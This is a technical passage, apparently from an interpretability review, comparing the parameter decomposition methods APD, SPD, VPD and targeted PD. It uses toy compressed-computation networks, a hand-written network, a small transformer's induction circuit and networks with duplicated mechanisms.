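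yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

The residual stream carries xᵢ to the output, so the MLP only has to add ReLU(xᵢ) for each of the 100 features, using 50 neurons. A naive solution gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network has a lower loss than this naive solution and responds similarly to all 100 features. For example, when feature 42 is 1 and the rest are zero, the output for feature 42 is about 1.6, while the target is 2. The residual stream contributes 1, so the MLP adds about 0.6 when it should add 1.

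Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They avoided the established term, computation in superposition, because they suspected their network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than that term implies.

### Neuron contributions and the removal test

To see which neurons work on which function, Braun and colleagues multiply how strongly each neuron reads feature i by how strongly it affects output i. A neuron that reads a feature with weight 0.5 and writes to the matching output with weight 0.4 contributes 0.2. Adding up the contributions of all the neurons that switch on gives the MLP's total effect, which is the 0.6 for feature 42. One can calculate the same numbers for a single component of a decomposition and compare them with the network's.

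APD started with 130 components because some usually stop responding to any input during training. For each of the 100 functions, it found a component that used the same neurons as the network, but the components' contributions were somewhat too small.

This measure covers only the effect of each feature on its own output. The MLP connects 100 features to 100 outputs, so the comparison leaves out 9,900 of the 10,000 pairs.

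Braun and colleagues also removed half of APD's components at random and ran the network with the rest. When they spared the components belonging to the active features, the output hardly changed. When they allowed those components to be removed as well, the error rose sharply. So most components specialise in one function. But the errors fell into two clusters in both versions of the test, because some components also carried part of a second function. Removing such a component raised the error whenever the second feature was active.

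### One block or a hundred parts

APD and SPD agree about W_in and disagree about W_out.

| Method | W_in | W_out |
|---|---|---|
| APD | 100 parts, one per function | about 100 parts, one per function |
| SPD | 100 parts, one per function | 50 rank-one parts, active together |

Bushnaq and colleagues interpret SPD's 50 parts as one component of rank 50, which contains all of W_out and is active on every input. They say they were originally unsure whether W_out contained a separate mechanism for each function or was a single mechanism that copies the neurons' results into the residual stream. After seeing SPD's result, they decided it was a single mechanism and attributed APD's answer to a badly chosen k, the average number of components that APD keeps per input.

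APD's answer is much more compact than SPD's. With 100 components and 8 bits per strength, its bit count is 14.6 bits for a rank-one part of W_out and about 407 bits for a block of rank 50. If both decompositions were equally faithful, a preference for short descriptions would favor APD's. The case for SPD's answer therefore depends on showing that APD's hundred parts don't reproduce what W_out does.

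Bushnaq and colleagues prefer their own result partly because SPD's parts don't contain pieces of a second function, and because the parts' neuron contributions match the network's more closely. These differences show that APD's run was less accurate, but neither is much evidence about W_out in particular. The comparison of contributions also treats the two methods differently. For APD, the formula uses each component's own share of W_out. For SPD, it combines each part of W_in with the whole of W_out, so the result would be the same however SPD had divided W_out. Bushnaq and colleagues also mention a better fit with theoretical predictions, but that theory was unpublished when they wrote.

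The removal test counts in APD's favour. Removing half of the components also removes their shares of W_out, yet the outputs for the active features were reasonably well preserved. If W_out could not be usefully divided, the removal should have damaged those outputs more.

A stronger argument for the block is that no nonlinearity follows W_out in this network, so it acts as a linear map, like the copying matrix with three features. Suppose we split W_out into 100 parts, each of which reads one feature's pattern of neuron activity and writes what the whole matrix would write for that pattern. Because W_out has rank at most 50, each part can supply on average only half of its own feature's signal.

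Letting each part write only to its own feature's output avoids the halving. These parts also add up to W_out, and each one supplies its output at full strength. But if we keep only the part for the active feature, we lose everything the MLP writes to the other 99 outputs. APD's decomposition is a reasonable approximation if those values are noise, but it omits part of the mechanism if the network was trained to produce them.

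### Tuning against a known answer

Changing one number can make SPD agree with APD. Bushnaq and colleagues varied β₃, which sets the penalty for marking a subcomponent as important. When β₃ was too low, one feature activated many parts of W_in. At an intermediate value, each feature had one part of W_in, and W_out had 50 parts. When β₃ was too high, W_out split into roughly one part per feature, much as in APD's result.

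In the last result, the importance values of the matching parts fell far below 1, many parts also had small importance values for other features, and the reconstruction error was high. These signs of a problem are visible without knowing the answer, though somebody who expected one mechanism per function could still have taken the result as a success. The signs don't settle the question about W_out, because a penalty that is too strong will distort any decomposition, including a correct one.

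APD's setting, k, is harder to get right. Braun and colleagues had trouble with both 1.28 and 1. On average one feature is active per input, so at 1.28 a batch of inputs usually has more places for components than active features, and APD spreads some functions over several components. At 1, about half of all batches have too few places, which rewards components that cover two functions. No fixed k fits every batch, and even choosing between these two values requires knowing how many mechanisms the network uses per input, which nobody would know for an ordinary network.

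Bushnaq and colleagues reply that β₃ needs much less careful tuning than k. They argue that in an idealised case, any value above zero would make the desired decomposition the best one. That case requires exact arithmetic, no random variation between batches, and inactive mechanisms that have no effect on the output. Compressed computation violates the last condition because its functions share neurons. β₃ then has to be low enough to keep the parts that matter and high enough to drop those that only contribute interference.

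The values they used also varied widely between toy models, from 0.003 for the five-feature model of superposition to 0.000005 for the largest network in this family. This partly reflects a different exponent in the penalty, so it doesn't contradict the claim that a range of values works within one network, but it does mean that a value can't simply be carried over from one network to another.

For networks without an answer key, they suggest some checks:

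- The decomposed network should perform almost as well as the original.
- The reconstruction error should be no larger than interference between mechanisms could explain.
- On most inputs, at least some importance values should reach 1. If they don't, β₃ is probably too high.
- The method should recover any mechanisms that are already known, such as the one for each word in a language model's embedding matrix.

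The third check would have caught the excessive splitting of W_out. No check in the list would clearly have caught APD's version. The second might have, but applying it requires an estimate of how much interference to expect.

### What the network was trained to do

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the network's advantage over the naive solution to the random directions in the residual stream.

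Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. When feature 1 has the value 1, the stream therefore also puts about 0.03, positive or negative, on each of the other 99 outputs, where the target is zero. The MLP can reduce the error by cancelling these values. Bhagat and colleagues show that its task is equivalent to computing

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a mixing matrix that contains the overlaps with their signs reversed. Nobody had planned the second term.

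This made it possible to test the two terms separately. A network that computes 50 of the ReLU functions perfectly and ignores the rest has a loss of 0.0833 per feature, since each ignored feature costs 1/6. An earlier post by the same group, also called *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), gives the trained network's loss as about 0.06. Bhagat and colleagues then changed M:

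- With M set to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat 0.0833.
- With random numbers in M, they beat it again, and a random symmetric M reproduced the original results almost exactly.
- As the random numbers grew, the loss fell at first, and it rose again once their typical size exceeded about 0.03.

Braun and colleagues thought the residual stream might only help with training. If so, a network already trained to the good solution should keep it when the mixing is removed. Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it. The loss immediately rose back to the naive level or higher.

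They also examined the weights and found that the neurons read and write mostly within the 50 directions that M strengthens most, while the MLP largely ignores the other 50. A network they constructed from M alone, without training, also beat the naive loss, but it did worse than the trained one and its weights were less sparse. They say they have not fully reverse-engineered the solution.

A rough calculation suggests how an additional task could lower the loss. Most of the reading weights are positive, so for a positive input the MLP behaves almost like a linear map, and its target is x + Mx. This map has only 50 directions. Without M, all 100 directions matter equally and the best 50 cover half of the target, which gives the naive loss of 0.0833. With M, some directions matter more, and the best 50 cover about 74 per cent. Adding the error from negative inputs, for which such an MLP outputs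 nothing, brings the loss to about 0.064. The same calculation predicts that the MLP supplies 0.63 of a feature's own ReLU, and Braun and colleagues observed 0.6 for feature 42. The estimate ignores some constraints on the weights, so the close agreement may be partly luck, but it doesn't assume that the MLP has a clever way of computing 100 functions.

The same calculation also bears on W_out. About half of the squared size of the MLP's output falls on outputs other than the active feature's own. Some of this off-target output cancels the overlaps and the rest is interference, but a decomposition that omits it doesn't reproduce the network closely. On this account, SPD's block is the more faithful description, although neither method's tests had established that.

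### What remains of the hundred mechanisms

If Bhagat and colleagues are right, "100 ReLU functions" describes the task the designers set and only loosely describes what the network learned. The 100 parts of W_in are still a correct decomposition, because a feature that is zero sends nothing through W_in, so removing its part doesn't change the output. Any W_in can be split exactly into one part per feature in this way, even if its weights are random. Recovering 100 sizeable parts shows that the network, unlike the naive solution, responds to all 100 features, but it doesn't show what the network computes from them.

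SPD's count of 100 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, so it couldn't have found more. The 50 parts it found in W_out were well below this limit.

A modified network now has a known mechanism of the intended kind. Training with squared error lets a network ignore half of its features, because a few large mistakes aren't penalised enough. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained with the fourth power of the error instead. The post version of the paper credits the idea to a comment by Lucius Bushnaq, one of SPD's developers.

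With squared error, the network computed half of the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than the naive solution's. Every other exponent tested above 2 had the same effect.

They could then work out most of the mechanism. Each feature switches on its own combination of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. W_out reverses the encoding almost exactly as a standard matrix formula (the pseudoinverse) would. To check that the codewords carry the information, they moved the activity produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. The second feature's output was then the largest in every case.

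Given the codewords, three numbers are enough to rebuild a network whose loss is only 13 per cent higher than the original's. They are the reading weight for neurons in the codeword, the reading weight for neurons outside it, and the scale of the output. Choosing five neurons out of 50 takes about 21 bits, so 100 codewords of that length take about 2,100 bits. Even with the three numbers added, this description is far shorter than a list of the network's 10,000 weights.

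The network's performance doesn't reveal its codewords. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a different set, with five neurons per codeword and as little overlap as possible, and the resulting network's loss was 12 per cent higher than the trained network's. Measured by behaviour and length, this set explains the trained network as well as the simplified version of its own codewords does, so only the weights show which set it uses.

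Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on this network but have not done so. W_in should again split into 100 parts, for the reason given above. The output matrix would be more informative. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) classes this kind of decoding as a linear readout, which suggests that the output matrix is a single block of rank 50. If a method returned 100 output parts, the experimenters could compare them with a mechanism they had worked out beforehand.

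### Two and three layers

Braun and colleagues also split the 50 neurons between two MLPs of 25 each, to test whether a method can find a mechanism that spans layers. The task stayed the same, and the trained network again used several neurons for each function, spread across both layers.

APD started with 200 components, on the assumption that about 100 would stop responding. Its components mostly matched single functions and included the right neurons from both layers. But more of them covered two functions than in the one-layer network, and some functions again needed several components. A fixed k makes both faults more likely.

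SPD split the two input matrices into parts for 100 functions and found 50 output parts, which were active together on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained a network with 102 features and 51 neurons in three layers. SPD found 102 functions and 51 output parts in that network, whereas APD struggled with networks deeper than two layers. SPD could use up to 400 subcomponents per matrix in the two-layer network and 500 in the three-layer one, so these limits don't explain the counts.

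Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the input parts by the feature they respond to and treated all the output parts as one component spanning every layer. APD's bit count supports this grouping, but it favours merging any parts that are always active together, even if they do unrelated things.

The argument from linearity is weaker in the deeper networks because later MLPs can read an earlier output matrix's output, so a nonlinearity follows every output matrix except the last. Bushnaq and colleagues expected a single block "for the same reasons" as in the one-layer network, but there they had been unsure at first and relied on SPD's own result. Finding the block again shows that SPD is consistent, but it doesn't independently confirm the answer.

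Another flaw in the two-layer decomposition was that the neuron contributions of SPD's parts tended to be slightly larger than the network's. The one-layer and three-layer decompositions didn't have this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect the settings.

They also report that the results for both deeper networks depended on the random seed, possibly because some starting points were unfavourable. This looks like a search failure, since the same loss led to the expected answer from other starting points. Comparing the final losses of the successful and unsuccessful runs would test this.

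## Harder tests: hand-written weights, an induction circuit and duplicated mechanisms

For the deeper compressed-computation networks, Bushnaq and colleagues relied partly on SPD's own results to decide what the right answer was. A hand-written network avoids that uncertainty because someone chose every weight. Braun and colleagues found one such network particularly hard to decompose with APD.

### Four functions with a switch each

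The network receives a number x between 0 and 5 and four control bits. Each bit switches on one function of x, which is the sum of a cosine, a sine and a constant with randomly chosen coefficients. The network outputs the sum of the functions that are on. Each bit is on 5 per cent of the time, so about 81 per cent of inputs have all four functions off.

Each function has ten ReLU neurons of its own, which Braun and colleagues picked at random from two MLP layers. A neuron reads x and its function's control bit, and adds its result to a single output number. For example, it could compute

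ReLU(x − t + 10 × bit − 10).

If the bit is off, the sum is negative for every x up to 5, so the neuron outputs zero. If the bit is on, the neuron outputs zero until x reaches the threshold t, then rises linearly. Ten such neurons with different thresholds can approximate a smooth curve with short straight segments. A function's neurons usually lie in both layers, so its value is complete only after the second layer.

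The right decomposition has four components, each containing the weights of one function's ten neurons. Each neuron helps compute only one function, so it's clear which component every weight belongs to.

APD's components reproduced the four curves almost perfectly, and most of the weights in each component belonged to a single function. But two components lacked their output weights in one of the layers, apparently because other components had absorbed them. Some components also contained weights that are zero in the network. Braun and colleagues call this result a "cherry-picked example" from many runs with different numbers of layers and functions, and say minor changes in the settings caused large divergences. They don't say how many runs failed, so the recovery rate is unknown.

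APD's bit count shows whether the misplaced weights score better under its criterion. Suppose every function has neurons in both layers and each strength takes 8 bits. A function's input weights have rank at most two in each layer, because its neurons read only x and one control bit. Its output weights have rank one, because they all write to the same number.

| Decomposition | Average bits per input |
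|---|---|
| Four components, one per function | 10.0 |
| The same, but one function's output weights in one layer belong to another component | 12.0 |
| The whole network as one component | 17.8 |

The planted decomposition has the shortest description of the three. Moving the output weights lengthens the description because the affected function then needs two components. The ideal criterion therefore did not cause the failure here, and the remaining possible causes are the search and APD's practical loss.

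Braun and colleagues suspect that APD was hard to train on this network because its weights were written by hand. If so, hand-written networks, whose mechanisms are known most reliably, are a poor guide to how well APD works on trained networks. Training a network on the same four functions and applying APD to it would test this.

Their other explanation is that the simplicity loss may penalise a component too heavily for having only a few weights in a layer. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a set of output weights of length 1 adds a penalty of 1 if it has its own component. Adding it to a component that already has output weights of length 1 in that layer raises the penalty by only 0.19. This favours absorption if APD would select the other component anyway, which could happen when the number of active components is fixed.

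### An induction circuit in a two-layer transformer

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) trained a small transformer on a task that requires an induction head and decomposed the model with a modified version of SPD.

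Each training sequence has 64 tokens. Most are random, but a marker token s appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The network has to output the token after the first s, which Christensen and Smith call m. For example, m is 42 in the shorter sequence 7 s 42 15 9 s.

The network has two attention layers with one head each, and no MLPs. Christensen and Smith expected it to solve the task in two steps:

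1. In the first layer, m attends to the s just before it and records that it follows an s.
2. In the second layer, the final s attends to the token with that record and copies its identity to the output.

They say that the task can't be solved any other way. In many transformers it could be, because the final s could copy the position of the first s and then attend to the next position. Their network probably can't do this, because it adds positional information to the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, but not to the values, which are what the head copies. So there are good reasons to expect the two-step circuit, but it came from training and wasn't written by hand. The reasoning also establishes only the route the information takes, and little about the weights.

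SPD needed a change to work on sequences. Its original predictors process one position at a time, so they could give two occurrences of the same word the same causal importance even if only one mattered. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer so that the predictors could use the rest of the sequence, and allowed up to 100 subcomponents per matrix. The table shows how many subcomponents were active on average at each position, and how many different ones the network used in total.

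| Matrix | First s | m | Final s | A random position | Different ones in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 value | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

This is close to the expected circuit. In the first layer, m's query matches the key of the first s, and m copies that token's value. In the second layer, the final s attends to m and copies its value in the same way.

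The 11 value subcomponents in the second layer are harder to judge. Christensen and Smith think the head needs several because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. But only about five are active on a typical input, and which five presumably depends on the token. The two-step description is consistent with either a single copying mechanism of rank 11, of which each token uses only a part, or several mechanisms for different groups of tokens.

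Several checks support the decomposition. The output hardly changed when Christensen and Smith kept only the important subcomponents, whether they replaced all the matrices at once or one layer at a time. Replacing one layer at a time matters in attention layers, because new queries and keys could match each other perfectly while using different directions from the original ones. Replacing only the queries or only the keys would expose this.

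They also tested how m finds the s before it. The first-layer key appears to match each token with the position that follows it. When they withheld the positional information from m's query, m's attention to the first s fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

The first layer's attention pattern matched the original less closely than the second layer's, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.385 compared with 0.002. The mismatch may have a harmless cause. If every token in the original network attends to its predecessor, only m's attention affects the answer, so SPD can mark the query as unimportant at every other position. Without a query, a head spreads its attention evenly. The decomposition would then correctly describe what the answer depends on, but omit that the same mechanism runs at the other positions.

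Christensen and Smith compared SPD with a simpler method that splits each matrix by singular value decomposition and repeatedly deletes the piece whose removal does the least harm. SPD matched the network's output with fewer parts, so its explanation is more compact, but a different compact explanation would also have passed this comparison.

They had no ground truth at the level of weights to score the decomposition against. They acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers, and that their evidence comes largely from ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues add in their VPD paper that no previous application of SPD had measured the effect of adversarially chosen ablations. The experiment is good evidence that SPD can find the right route through a small transformer, but weaker evidence that it divides the weights correctly.

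### Explaining only some of the inputs

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small on two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Two sentences don't require most of the network's mechanisms, so a decomposition could easily substitute different mechanisms for the real ones. A few rank-one subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly into the output, while unused subcomponents made the total match the original weights. They often saw signs of this: the last layer had more active subcomponents than it needed, which let the other layers stay very sparse.

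The decomposition itself creates this compact alternative. To discourage it, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that a substitute in one layer also had to work alongside the original weights.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) also point out in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that a handful of inputs produces activations in only a few directions, so the components can take arbitrary values in all other directions. Removing such a component could then have unpredictable effects on other inputs.

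Their method, targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), trains on two streams of data. The target stream contains the inputs that the researcher wants to explain, and the non-target stream is a sample of the network's ordinary training data. For each weight matrix W, the network runs with

W′ = Σ mᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ + m_Δ × Δ, where Δ = W − Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ.

On target data, the masks work as in VPD. An adversary can remove any share of the remainder Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On other data, Δ stays in place. The importance penalty counts the use of subcomponents on both target and non-target data, but it doesn't count Δ. A mechanism that works only on non-target data therefore moves into Δ, where it adds nothing to the penalty.

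Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on two toy models also used to test SPD. In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, they chose three input features as the target, and tPD returned exactly three parts of the input matrix. This took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition.

The other test used the toy model of superposition with an identity matrix in the middle. When the target contained only one feature, tPD recovered just the rank-one slice of the identity matrix that copies that feature. The slice is enough to explain the feature, although the network contains the whole matrix. When the target contained three features, tPD recovered the whole matrix.

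### Two routes to the same answer

A network may also have two mechanisms that can each do the same job alone. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* lists as an open question how hard it would be to find all the parallel modules in such a network.

Suppose a network copies a token by two routes, A and B. Each route adds 10 to the score of the right token, and the other 15 tokens in the vocabulary each have a score of 0. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities.

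| Routes present | Score of the right token | Its probability | Divergence from the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 | almost 1 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| B only | 10 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.0625 | 2.77 |

One route alone saturates the softmax, bringing the probability so close to 1 that the other route can add almost nothing. Dropping B makes the decomposition's output worse by 0.0007 and halves its importance penalty, so keeping both routes scores worse than keeping one unless the penalty is extremely weak. The criterion therefore causes the miss, and a better search would still return only one route, chosen arbitrarily.

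The exponent p in the importance penalty can change this. Suppose the decomposition gives both routes an importance of 0.5. The masks then never remove more than half of either route, so the right token's score never falls below 10 and the output is as good as with A alone. With p = 2, the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for keeping A alone, so the criterion favors keeping both. With p = 1, the penalties are equal, and with any p below 1, dropping one route has the lower penalty.

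Adversarial ablation doesn't solve the problem, just as it couldn't distinguish between the two formulas in the combined XOR network. If A counts as important and B doesn't, the adversary can remove any amount of B, and the right token's probability stays at 0.9993 or higher.

Removing one of two duplicates doesn't harm the output but removing both does, so VPD can protect the output by keeping just one. The reverse case is parts that cancel each other out, which VPD has to keep together.

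### A copying network with a spare

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a network with this kind of redundancy. The network receives one of 15 numbers followed by an equals sign and has to repeat the number. It has two attention layers with one head each, then a linear projection and a softmax over 16 tokens. During training, they dropped each attention layer's contribution with a probability of 0.4, but always kept at least one of the two. In more than half of the draws, one layer had to do the copying alone, which forced the network to learn the task separately in each layer. The projection has no duplicate and is always necessary.

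They report that the decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, but don't say how many. The missing parts ended up in Δ, so the decomposition still added up exactly to the network's weights.

They found the losses with a test that doesn't require knowing the correct mechanisms in advance. The test compares the effect of removing a subcomponent from the full network with the effect of removing it from the bare circuit, which contains only the subcomponents counted as active. If the subcomponent has a duplicate in Δ or among the inactive parts, removing it should do more damage in the bare circuit. In the example with routes A and B, removing A causes a divergence of 0.0007 in the full network and almost 2.77 in a circuit that contains only A.

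The test is reliable only under two conditions:

- Removing the subcomponent from the full network must do almost no damage. Otherwise the network's behaviour breaks down, and the two divergences are no longer comparable.
- Removing it from the bare circuit must do measurable damage, so that there is something to compare.

Vigouroux and Sharkey flagged a subcomponent if removing it increased the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full network but by more than 0.2 in the circuit. Most subcomponents don't meet both conditions, so the test gives no information about them. It could also miss a third copy of a mechanism when the circuit already contains two, because removing either of those two would not damage the circuit.

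They also applied the test to two decompositions of language models. One covered the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" in a transformer with 12 blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP. This decomposition appeared to capture all the relevant computation. In another experiment that supports this, they removed the subcomponents specific to one of these prompts from the full network, and it could no longer complete that prompt. An intact duplicate would have preserved the ability.

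The other decomposition covered CSS, the language for styling web pages, in the smaller language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed with VPD. It returned 1,638 subcomponents. Here the test gave preliminary evidence that some redundant mechanisms were hidden in Δ. The importance exponent fell to 0.4 by the end of this run, but only to 1 in the numpy and pandas run. This difference fits the calculation above, although the two runs also differed in many other ways.

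### What suffices and what the network implements

One could reply that the decomposition found what the researchers asked for, which was the smallest set of parts that reproduces the output on each input. One copying layer is such a set. A researcher who only wants to predict the intact network's output can ignore the other copying layer.

This reply correctly describes the loss function but not what its designers want it to achieve. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a part of the network's parameters that is necessary and sufficient for the output on a given input, and they say this part should contain all the mechanisms the network uses on that input. If a mechanism is perfectly duplicated, either copy is sufficient for the output, so neither is necessary.

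Their definition of causal importance has the same problem, because no assignment of zeros and ones to A and B fits it. A and B can't both be 0, because removing them together destroys the output, and neither can be 1, because removing it alone changes almost nothing.

It is therefore true that route A suffices on this input, but saying that the network copies tokens through route A is at best incomplete. As in the combined XOR network, removing one route leaves the behaviour intact. Vigouroux and Sharkey mention this as a danger for unlearning (deleting a piece of knowledge from a model). They add that the problem is also unsolved for full decompositions, though it may be more serious in tPD because Δ absorbs whatever is inactive.

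Mechanisms in ordinary networks may rarely be exact duplicates. *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* describes dog-breed classifiers that have separate detectors for snouts and ears. Almost every photograph shows both features, and either detector, if good enough, could identify the breed alone, yet real classifiers develop both detectors. A decomposition could leave out the snout detector on photographs that show both features. But if the data include some dogs whose ears are hidden, the decomposition has to represent the snout detector because the classifier needs it for those inputs.

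In a language model, VPD can also keep components whose roles partly overlap. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two key subcomponents that it found in the same attention layer. Both work with the same query subcomponent, and their roles mostly overlap.

Both layers of the copying network are present and working on every input, so no input separates them. An experimenter could separate them by dropping one layer at a time during the decomposition as well, because the remaining layer would then be necessary. In an ordinary network, the experimenter would first have to guess which parts duplicate each other.
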